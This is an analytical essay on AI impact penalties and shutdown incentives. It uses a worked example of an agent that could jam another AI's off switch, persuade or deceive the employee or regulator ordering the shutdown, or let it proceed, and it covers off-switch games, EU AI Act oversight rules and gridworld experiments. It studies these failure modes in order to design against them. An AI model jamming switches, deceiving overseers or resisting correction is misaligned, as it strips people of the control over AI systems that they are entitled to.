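The penalty for jamming the switch also applies to anything else the agent does that keeps the second AI running when it would otherwise have stopped. Suppose the employee has confused two programs, and the bad letters came from the other one. If the agent points this out and the employee cancels the shutdown, the agent incurs the same penalty as if it had jammed the switch, whereas staying silent incurs none. A lie that got the shutdown cancelled would also incur that penalty, so the every-change version discourages honest advice as much as manipulation.

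Suppose instead that nobody wants a shutdown, but a power failure is about to destroy the second AI and the agent could move it to another machine first. As with the jammed switch, the second AI is off in the baseline and running after the agent acts. An every-change penalty discourages both the rescue and the jamming, while a losses-only penalty discourages neither. No choice of $\beta$ makes the penalty treat them differently, because the second AI's option values are the same in both cases. The designer could offer a reward larger than $\beta$ for the rescue, but if that reward is for keeping the second AI running, the agent can also earn it by jamming the switch.

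*Be Considerate* quotes the basic case for ignoring gains, which Amodei and colleagues made in 2016. They treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, so they see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising every change can impede desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no extra cost. People would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. In another version, the penalty depends on the total mass of waste released, so the system may choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields more waste that is harmless. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty needs some information about which changes are good. Designers can include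 this information through the value functions in the sum, but how to choose those functions is an open problem. For the second AI, designers would have to specify in advance when its survival is welcome.

Lowering the penalty weight $\lambda$ reduces the drawbacks of counting every change, but it also weakens the protection. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of good values may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

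Outside the smallest gridworlds, the penalty may hinder the task itself only modestly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied an attainable utility penalty, with a single random auxiliary reward, to large, randomly generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with little overhead. However, this overhead concerns only the assigned task, not any help the agent might have given unasked.

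Penalising only harm can reduce helpfulness too. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced harm in the cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the overall rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. With an automatic check that identified the exact code behind any damage, harm fell to 20.7% and the rate of favours rose to 87%. The penalty applied to specific harmful acts, not to option values, so the figures don't carry over to the office. They do suggest that telling an agent what its actions have broken can work better than penalising it.

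### Newer designs

Designers haven't settled on either variant. In 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* still penalized only falls in the agent's own auxiliary values. It described methods that merely avoid negative effects as too conservative. The added reward that led its agents to smash the vat and free the trapped person is a second term:

$$R_{emp}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{others},a) - Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\Big).$$

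Here, $N$ is the number of random auxiliary rewards, and $s^{others}$ is the situation from the other agent's position. The formula has no absolute value and no cut-off at zero, so the agent gains reward when the other agent's prospects improve. If the other agent were the second AI, the term would reward the invoice agent for jamming the switch, despite the stepwise baseline. With the running example's option values, the term is 1 for jamming and 0 for doing nothing.

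Two other recent designs count changes in both directions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds up the absolute differences between several overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious alternative, so an action is penalised even if every overseer rates it *better* than the alternative. Nayebi averages absolute changes in the expected values of the auxiliary rewards. In his single-step version, "inaction" means that the world stays exactly as it is, even if other people are about to change it. If a designer included the second AI's option value in that average, the employee's shutdown would count as a change and a successful jam would not, because the comparison is with a world in which the employee does nothing either. This term alone would then favour the jam, even though it counts every change.

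## Counting an AI's options only through its principal

Direct counting makes the second AI's shutdown a loss even if nobody has any further use for that AI. But the company runs the second AI to get letters answered, so the AI's options matter to the company and need not also matter separately. Counting through the principal therefore includes those options only for their value to the company. If the company decides to scrap the second AI, shutting it down should then count as no loss.

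Suppose for now that the employee has the authority to speak for the company, so that the principal and the corrector are the same. The case is harder when the corrector lacks that authority.

### The case for counting through the principal

The closest published parallel is the human-empowerment objective in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They object that relative reachability and attainable utility measure what an action rules out from the agent's point of view, not what people can do. Their agent maximises what people can do instead of being penalised for changing it, but AI systems count towards the total for the same reason, which is that people can do things with them.

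A designer could also build the proposal from the caring coefficients in *Be Considerate*, giving the company a positive coefficient and the second AI a coefficient of zero. The invoice agent would still have a reason to avoid accidentally wrecking the second AI, because some of the company's goals depend on that AI and would be out of reach without it.

Two other difficulties with direct counting also disappear. The second AI's arbitrary reward scale no longer matters, because it doesn't affect what the company can do. (The company's goals need a common scale too, but Heitzig and Potham give each goal a value between 0 and 1, so that nobody with enormous utilities can dominate the sum.) The penalty no longer uses the second AI's old reward function either, so retraining no longer incurs the loss of 0.8. If the company retrains the second AI to answer letters correctly, the penalty covers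 only what the company can no longer get done, such as very fast replies. That loss is small if engineers can restore the old version.

### The shutdown with three goals

We can test whether the proposal removes the incentive to obstruct the employee by giving the company three possible goals with equal weight. One is to have letters answered in Finnish, which only the second AI can do. Another is to have the second AI switched off. The third is to pay salaries, which doesn't involve the second AI. A goal is worth 1 if the company has attained it or can attain it at once, 0.9 if it is one step away, and 0 if it is out of reach.

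| State of the office | Letters in Finnish | Second AI off | Salaries paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI on, switch working | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second AI off for good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second AI on, switch jammed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The starting-state baseline is the first row. The inaction baseline is the second row, because the employee would have gone ahead without the agent. The penalty is calculated by subtracting the row that results from the agent's choice from the baseline row, applying the losses-only or every-change rule to each difference, and averaging over the three goals. For example, compared with the inaction baseline, jamming the switch lowers the second goal from 1 to 0 and raises the first from 0 to 1, so the losses-only penalty is 1/3 and the every-change penalty is 2/3.

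| The agent's course | Starting state, losses only | Starting state, every change | Inaction, losses only | Inaction, every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the shutdown | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0 | 0 |
| Jams the switch | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Talks the employee out of it | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.367 |

These figures are in units of $\beta$. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, they recur at every step, as before, so the totals are ten times as large. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the last two columns apply once, at the step when the agent acts.

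The clearest improvement is in the third column of figures. Under direct counting, an agent that gained an extra 0.1 in total from the second AI's survival would jam the switch at any $\beta$. Now jamming the switch has a penalty of 0.333, because the company can no longer turn the second AI off. The total penalty is $3.33\beta$ with the inaction baseline and $0.333\beta$ with the stepwise baseline, so a $\beta$ above 0.03 or 0.3, respectively, deters that agent.

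Unlike direct counting, this penalty also distinguishes a rescue from a jam. If a power failure is about to destroy the second AI and the agent moves it to another machine, the company ends up with a running AI and a working switch. The losses-only penalty for the move is 0.033, a tenth of the penalty for the jam. It isn't zero because turning the second AI off would now take one more step. The penalty is the same when the agent points out that the employee has confused two programs.

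With the starting-state baseline, the proposal helps much less. It reduces the total penalty for allowing the shutdown from $10\beta$ under direct counting to $3.33\beta$, but the agent can still avoid all of it by interfering. Under direct counting, jamming the switch and changing the employee's mind were equally good ways to interfere. Under the proposal, jamming the switch has a total penalty of $3\beta$, only slightly less than allowing the shutdown, while changing the employee's mind has none, so the agent now has more incentive to persuade the employee than to sabotage the switch. A false story about the second AI's importance avoids the penalty just as well as a true one, provided that the switch still works afterwards.

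### How the list of goals affects the result

Equal weights make the jam and the shutdown look almost equally bad. More generally, let $w_1$ be the total weight on goals that need the second AI and $w_2$ the weight on having it off. With the starting-state baseline and a losses-only penalty, the shutdown loses $w_1$ and the jam loses $0.9\,w_2$, so the agent prefers the jam if

$$w_1 > 0.9\,w_2.$$

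For an every-change penalty the threshold is $0.8\,w_2$. Persuasion is better than the shutdown whenever $w_1$ is above zero.

A designer could easily meet the condition for a jam by accident, because a capable assistant can do many things that nothing else in the office can do but can be off in only one way. If the list contains ten goals that need the second AI, one for having it off and one for salaries, the shutdown loses 10/12 (0.833) and the jam only 0.075. The more useful the second AI is, the stronger the agent's reason to jam its switch. The longer list also weakens the protection under an inaction baseline, where the losses-only penalty for the jam falls from 0.333 to 0.083.

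Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their own measure can be distorted in this way, because some goals come in many more variations than others and a designer can tilt the result by choosing how finely to divide them. They suggest, among other things, making every possible state of the world a goal. In a model where every arrangement of the office can exist with the second AI either on or off, that would give the two sides equal weight again. But $w_1$ would still exceed $0.9\,w_2$, so the agent would slightly prefer the jam to the shutdown.

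The penalty barely counts the second AI's bad behaviour while the company can still switch it off. Suppose the goal of keeping customers replaces the salaries, and is worth only 0.5 if the bad letters never stop. While the switch works, the goal is still worth 0.9, because the company could turn the second AI off and then keep its customers. Jamming the switch lowers that value to 0.5, so the losses-only penalty for jamming under the starting-state baseline rises to $(0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.433$, which is now higher than the 0.333 for the shutdown. But persuading the employee to keep the second AI still has no penalty, however many customers the company goes on to lose.

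### Why the principal's own choice counts as a loss

The penalty for the shutdown doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI systems. Suppose that a person can move the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. Whatever the person can reach from $s'$, they can also reach from $s$, by going to $s'$ first. If we ignore distance and chance, the value of every goal therefore satisfies

$$V_x(s') \le V_x(s).$$

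A person's choice can only preserve or reduce their options. If they can't get back to $s$, they have lost at least one option. With discounting, a choice can also bring a goal closer, as when "second AI off" rises from 0.9 to 1, but a losses-only penalty ignores that gain. So any measure that compares a person's options before and after an irreversible choice records a loss, even if the choice was what they wanted.

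The agents that took the sushi in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues were preserving their own options, but an agent that counted the diner's options would also have a reason to take it. Someone with a full plate can eat the meal, save it or give it away, and eating it ends all three options. Selling a house or signing a binding contract also removes options. People often value options because they expect to use one and give up the rest, and an agent with a starting-state baseline has a reason to stop them from doing so.

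The loss is small if the shutdown can be reversed. Suppose the company could switch the second AI back on one step after the shutdown. The Finnish letters would then be worth 0.9 instead of 0, and the losses-only penalty for allowing the shutdown would fall from 0.333 to 0.033, well below the 0.300 penalty for jamming the switch. Keeping a copy of the second AI would therefore remove the reason to jam the switch, though a small reason to talk the employee out of using it would remain. But some corrections have to be final, such as deleting a model because it is dangerous.

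An inaction baseline avoids the problem only if the principal would have made the same choice without the agent. Obeying the principal's instruction to switch off the second AI still incurs a total penalty of $3.33\beta$ with the inaction baseline or $0.333\beta$ with the stepwise one, each a third of the corresponding penalty under direct counting.

The same applies when the agent reports a fault and the employee shuts the second AI down two steps later. With the inaction baseline, the report incurs a total penalty of $2.7\beta$. Under direct counting, the agent could avoid the whole penalty by jamming the switch before making the report. When the second AI's options are counted only through its principal, jamming the switch first would incur $3\beta$, which is more than the penalty for the report alone. But the agent incurs no penalty if it reports the fault and then persuades the employee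 to ignore it.

### Measuring options before the choice

The comparison goes wrong because it looks at the principal's options after the choice. It could instead look at how well each possible goal would turn out given the agent's plan, before the employee decides. If the agent plans to stand aside, the goal of having letters in Finnish is worth 1, because an employee who wanted them would not press the switch. The goal of having the second AI off is worth 0.9, so nothing is lost. If the agent plans to jam the switch, the second goal falls to 0. It also falls to 0 if the agent plans to talk the employee out of the shutdown *whatever* the employee wants, so this measure penalises manipulation as much as jamming. Honest information that changes only a mistaken employee's mind incurs no such penalty.

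*Human Control* (2023) analyses a condition of this kind called non-obstruction, which Turner had proposed. It requires that if a human's values changed, and their behaviour changed accordingly, they would still do at least as well with the agent as if it had shut down. The paper proves that this is equivalent to the combination of obedience, meaning the agent shuts down when told to, and vigilance, meaning the human tells it to whenever carrying on would be worse. The theorem covers only the agent's own shutdown, so applying it to the second AI's shutdown goes beyond what the paper proves. It also shows that the measure depends on the human's vigilance. If an employee fails to notice bad letters, obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

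An ordinary impact penalty can't easily use this idea, because it compares states of the world, and a state in which the second AI is off contains no trace of what the employee would have done with other goals. The agent would need a model of how the principal behaves under each goal. Heitzig and Potham include such a model. Their measure of one person's power is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},$$

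where $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person attains goal $g$ from state $s$, given how people with that goal tend to act. They argue for setting $\zeta$ to 2, which favours goals that the person can attain reliably. The unit is a bit, and each extra bit means twice as many attainable goals.

With the values from the office, the company has $\log_2(1 + 0.81 + 1) \approx 1.49$ bits while the second AI is on and the switch works. It has exactly 1 bit after either a shutdown or a jam. By this measure, shutdown and jamming are equally bad and persuasion is better than either, much as with the starting-state baseline. The tie follows from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, under which power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in *empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's control over its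 surroundings. An agent that replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase and then broke it might leave empowerment unchanged, because it had exchanged one option for another.

Heitzig and Potham's agent eventually carries out an irreversible order, because if it never did, the person would not have had that option. But it may ask for confirmation first. In their example, a person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time the agent asks. The agent acts after the person has given the same answer $k$ times in a row, and otherwise starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, their formula gives the person a discounted chance of success of 0.891 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so one confirmation is best. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for the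 office, the delay outweighs the protection against mistakes, so the agent should obey at once.

A good colleague would also ask "are you sure?" before a permanent shutdown, but a second result is less reassuring. In this example, the robot can disable two buttons, one that lets a person pause it and one that lets the person destroy it. Each working button gives the person one more bit of power. The person has 100 bits while the robot is active and helping, and 90 when it isn't. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot keeps the pause button working if the person would use it in fewer than about one step in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it, because one extra bit doesn't make up for the risk of losing ten bits permanently. When pauses are rare, the chance of a press must be below about 0.1% per step, by the paper's approximation, for the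 robot to keep the destroy button working.

The result concerns the robot's own buttons, but the calculation uses only how much power the person loses when the robot stops helping. If the company relied enough on the second AI, an agent controlling that AI's buttons would therefore have the same reason to allow a pause and prevent a permanent shutdown. Heitzig and Potham list "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" as a possible effect of their objective, and leave open whether it is undesirable. They have proved what the objective favours in small models and plan to study larger ones.

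### What the principal wants

An obvious reply is that the penalty should measure what the company wants, not everything it could do. If the company no longer wants letters in Finnish, losing the ability to send them does no harm. The next table shows the losses-only penalties per step when all the weight is on a single goal, which depends on what the agent believes about the company.

| Baseline and course | Agent believes the company is better off without the second AI | Agent believes the company needs the second AI |
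|---|---|---|
| Starting state: allows the shutdown | 0 | 1 |
| Starting state: jams the switch | 0.9 | 0 |
| Starting state: persuades the employee | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction: allows the shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction: jams the switch | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction: persuades the employee | 0.1 | 0 |

The measure based on preferences solves the problem if the principal chooses well and the agent knows it, because allowing the shutdown then has no penalty under either baseline and jamming the switch has a large one. But if the agent thinks the employee is making a mistake, the starting-state baseline gives it three times as strong a reason to interfere as the measure based on options did. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to jam the switch, but it also loses the reason to leave the switch alone, which the measure based on options gave it whether or not it agreed with the employee's decision.

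An unsure agent can weight the two columns by their probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the company being better off without the second AI. With the starting-state baseline, allowing the shutdown has an expected penalty of $1 - q$ and jamming the switch has an expected penalty of $0.9q$, so the agent prefers jamming if $q$ is below about 0.53. This is the same condition as before, with probabilities in place of the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Persuasion has no penalty at any $q$, so the agent has some reason to try it unless it is certain that the employee is right.

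The agent also has to find out what the company wants. Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals because goals change and because behaviour often fits many goals equally well. As a middle way, they suggest an agent that starts out ignorant and replaces the plain sum over possible goals with an average based on its changing beliefs. How quickly it learned and unlearned would determine whether it was closer to an agent that keeps people's options open or to one that serves their current wishes. The employee's decision to press the switch would then be evidence about what the company wants.

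### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when that evidence is enough to make an agent defer. The robot in the paper tries to maximise a human's utility directly, rather than keep its impact low, but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It has a possible action worth $U$ to the human, and three choices. It can take the action and bypass the human's off switch, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or wait and let the human decide, which yields $U$ if the human allows the action and 0 otherwise.

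A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive. The benefit of waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is then

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The robot's gain from the off switch is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could do either good or harm. The robot gains because the human uses the switch only when the action would do harm.

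The game is about the robot's own switch, but the same arithmetic applies to the second AI's switch if $U$ is how much better off the company is with the second AI running. Suppose the agent thinks that $U$ is $+1$ with probability 0.7 and $-1$ with probability 0.3. Jamming the switch has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Letting a rational employee decide has an expected value of 0.7, because the employee keeps the second AI running if $U$ is $+1$ and turns it off if $U$ is $-1$. The agent therefore does better by 0.3 if it leaves the switch alone, even though it expects the second AI to be useful.

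Now suppose the employee decides wrongly with probability $e$ in either case. Leaving the decision to the employee is worth $0.7(1-e) - 0.3e = 0.7 - e$, which is better than jamming only if $e$ is below 0.3. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent defers as long as the employee is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the second AI is useful, it defers only if the employee's error rate is below 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational, and should otherwise prevent apparent mistakes. They find this reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car with a toddler alone inside, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

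They also allow for errors that become rarer as more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the benefit of waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how steeply the chance of the human's approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice contains information. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the overruling were random. If the robot models the human as an ordinary part of the environment, the first term is zero and waiting is never better than both alternatives. Most impact penalties model the human this way, so the agent learns nothing about the second AI from the employee's decision to turn it off.

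More uncertainty makes a robot more willing to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. The invoice agent, for example, could jam the switch while it read the second AI's letters.

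Later work mostly confirms that deference depends on these assumptions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers the human's preferences can always do better than one that just follows orders. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even an uncertain agent might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be sure that it would learn people's actual preferences.

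An agent could respect people's preferences in how it acts as well as in the outcome it brings about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would probably care whether it had tried to evade an order expressing them. It might then leave the switch alone even if it thought the employee was wrong. But the designer would have to add that concern to the objective separately, since none of the impact penalties above depends on whether the agent disobeyed anyone on the way to the final state.

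### Agents that know more than their principal

A rational principal can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that the human and the AI assistant each see only part of the situation. In its main example, a person wants some files deleted and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The assistant doesn't know the version, but knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations of system version and code type are equally likely.

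| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75, the best they can achieve. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person because it knows, and the person doesn't, that legacy code can't do much damage.

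In the office, the invoice agent and the employee also know different things. The agent works on the same machines as the second AI and may have seen it do good work that the employee has not seen, while the employee may have heard complaints that the agent has not. If both try to do what is best for the company, the agent could sometimes be right to keep the second AI running against the employee's orders.

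Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. The invoice agent could therefore tell the employee all it knows about the second AI and leave the decision there. Telling the employee only part of it could make the agent defer less. In some of their games, an assistant that can send only a limited message defers less often than it would with no communication at all.

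## When the corrector is not the AI's principal

So far, the employee who wants the second AI off has acted for the company that AI serves. Often someone else has the power to correct an AI system. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a system it wants to keep, and a developer can retire a model its customers depend on. If the penalty counts the second AI's options only through the people who benefit from them, the agent may have a reason to side with those people against a corrector who has every right to act.

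### Who may correct an AI system

The European Union's AI Act gives several parties this power at once. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them so that human overseers can disregard or reverse the output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk must suspend use and inform the regulator. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe its system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

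None of these articles requires the users' consent. Regulators can also overrule the companies. If a system breaks the rules, Article 79 allows a national authority to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 93 lets the Commission request that providers restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, which are large models that serve as the basis for many products.

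The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, sets the dates when Articles 14 and 20 start to apply but doesn't change their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Commission may limit both articles for some products if other EU law protects people equally well. The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office the only enforcer for many systems whose provider developed the underlying model. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, although regulators can't yet use it to enforce the high-risk rules.

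Article 14 concerns the design of the system under oversight. It doesn't mention a different AI system interfering with the stop button. If the invoice agent jammed the second AI's stop button, the people overseeing the second AI would lose a power the law is meant to give them, even if the provider had designed that AI correctly.

AI companies have their own rules about whose instructions count. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to follow a chain of command. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* gives the order in an earlier version as OpenAI's own rules, then developers, then users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy for Claude. The chapter *Understanding Principals* lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and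 the users, so a regulator is not one of them. Anthropic has the most authority, and government regulation can influence its decisions, so a regulator's orders reach Claude through Anthropic.

A chain of command ranks instructions, so users can't overrule the developer however many of them there are. An impact penalty instead adds up what people stand to lose, which means enough users can outweigh the developer, and the agent calculates the total. OpenAI seems wary of giving models that kind of job. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

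### One user and one regulator

Suppose the second AI now also decides which customers may pay in instalments. A regulator finds that it treats some of them unfairly and orders a permanent shutdown. One user, a customer, has two equally important goals: to arrange instalments immediately, which only the second AI can do, and to receive a correct invoice, which doesn't involve that AI. The regulator's only goal is to have the second AI off.

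Goals have the same values as in the three-goal example. At the start, the second AI is running and the switch works, so both of the user's goals are worth 1 and the regulator's goal, one step away, is worth 0.9.

With the starting-state baseline and a losses-only penalty that counts only the user, the penalty is 0.5 per step for allowing the shutdown and 0 for jamming the switch. The principal and the corrector are different people here, so the penalty leaves out the corrector's loss of control over the switch.

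The designer can add the regulator. If $w_U$ is the user's weight and $w_R$ the regulator's, allowing the shutdown costs $0.5\,w_U$ and jamming costs $0.9\,w_R$. The agent therefore prefers to jam the switch if

$$w_U > 1.8\,w_R.$$

With equal weights, the agent prefers the shutdown. If the penalty counts every change, the threshold falls slightly, to 1.6, because the shutdown also brings the regulator's goal one step closer, which adds to the penalty. Talking the regulator out of the order still incurs no penalty, whatever the weights.

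### A thousand users

A successful product has more than one user. The next table gives the losses-only penalties per step, in units of $\beta$, when the regulator and each user have a weight of 1.

| The agent's course | Starting state, one user and the regulator | Starting state, 1,000 users and the regulator | Inaction, 1,000 users and the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the shutdown | 0.5 | 500 | 0 |
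| Jams the switch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Persuades the regulator | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the regulator's loss becomes negligible as the number of users grows. Two users together lose 1, which already exceeds the regulator's loss of 0.9. To offset a thousand users, the regulator would need a weight of about 556, and the designer would have to raise that weight as the product gained users.

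Other ways of combining people's losses have their own problems. A designer could average the users' losses and treat them all as one party, which gives the same result as having a single user. But if the designer splits them into households and businesses, there are two parties with a loss of 0.5 each, and the agent jams the switch. The designer could instead count only the largest loss to any one party, which is 0.5 for the shutdown and 0.9 for the jam, however many users there are. But if one user cares only about instalments, that user loses 1 from the shutdown, and the agent jams the switch. The designer could also give the power to correct priority over everything in the sum, instead of a weight within it.

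Counting the regulator as one more person with a preference also misdescribes its job. Article 79 concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fair sum would include the people at risk. Suppose each of them has one goal, fair treatment, worth 0.9 while the regulator can still step in and 0.5 after the agent jams the switch. Each then loses 0.4 from the jam, and about 1,250 of them outweigh the thousand users. The sum would then reflect what is at stake, but only if the designer had listed everyone affected and the agent could estimate each person's loss, and finding these things out is a large part of what regulators do.

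The inaction baseline avoids weighing the number of users against the regulator. The users' loss is already in the baseline, so the penalty for jamming the switch is the regulator's full weight. If the penalty counted every change, including the users' gains, it would rise to 501.

This protection depends on the regulator keeping its full weight. If the designer scales the weights so that they add up to 1, the regulator's share is 1/1001. Suppose again that the agent earns an extra 0.1 in total from the second AI's survival. With the regulator at full weight, a $\beta$ above 0.01 is enough to deter the agent under the inaction baseline, and a $\beta$ above 0.1 is enough under the stepwise baseline. With the scaled weights, these thresholds rise to about 10 and 100. With $\beta$ that high, the penalty for anything that inconvenienced all the users would be so large that the agent might do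 very little work.

The number of users matters again when the agent itself sets off the correction. Article 26 requires deployers to report certain risks to the regulator, and a deployer may well learn of such a risk from an AI agent. Suppose the invoice agent reports the unfair decisions and the regulator shuts the second AI down two steps later. The second AI would have kept running without the report, so under the inaction baseline the report incurs a total penalty of $4.05\beta$ with one user and $4{,}050\beta$ with a thousand. Jamming the switch beforehand incurs a penalty of $9\beta$. If the agent has some reason to make the report, it therefore does better to jam the switch first once there are three or more users, though staying silent would incur an even smaller penalty.

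### Experiments with a user and a bystander

No experiment has tested these sums with a regulator, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often helping one person takes options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, they placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five gridworld with walls and movable boxes. They measured each simulated person's *empowerment*, defined here as the mutual information between that person's next three actions and the state that follows. Informally, this is how much difference the person's actions make. A bystander who ends up in the same place whatever they do has an empowerment of zero.

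The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
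|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row comes closest to the jammed switch, because freezing the bystander directly removes their ability to act. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. With the empowerment objective, the assistant that could move any box did less harm than the one that could only move a box it stood next to, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user.

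The paper also has a theorem about when the bystander loses overall. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, counting later effects as well. Let $\eta$ be how much more often, over the whole run, the assistant chooses trade-offs than the reference assistant does, and let $\epsilon_{out}$ be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else. The bystander is worse off if

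$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{out}.$$

This point is nearly trivial, but it makes clear that the harm depends on what the assistant chooses to do, and that a layout with opportunities for harm isn't enough to cause it.

These percentages also depend on the choice of baseline. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. The bystander counted as having lost empowerment because the baseline was an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes moves such a box. The bystander would have lost no empowerment compared with an assistant that does nothing, so some of the rates would probably be lower with an inaction baseline.

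Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that gave the user and the bystander equal weight. They compared it with the user-only empowerment objective in 106 layouts where the user-only objective had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know which actions are available to each of them. The designer who chooses $w_R$ has the same problem.

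They also point out that a state can remain reachable even when a person's own actions no longer influence whether it comes about, and that relative reachability doesn't register this loss. This applies to the office, where the invoice agent locked the switch with its own password. A penalty meant to protect the regulator therefore has to measure what the regulator can do.

The assistants in these experiments had no impact penalty, and the bystander had no authority over the user or the assistant. The results are good evidence that an agent can easily harm someone its objective leaves out, but a designer can't use them to decide how large the corrector's weight should be.

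### Missing and malicious principals

An AI system can outlast its principal, for example if the company goes bankrupt and nobody cancels the server on which the second AI answers letters. If the penalty counts the second AI's options only through the company, shutting down that AI adds no penalty under any baseline. That seems right unless other people have come to rely on the system, such as former customers who use it to get copies of old invoices. If the designer counts them, they can outweigh a regulator, just as the thousand users did. But if the designer counts nobody, jamming the switch adds no penalty either, and the agent would do it for the slightest advantage in its own task. The penalty therefore needs to count the corrector even when the principal no longer exists.

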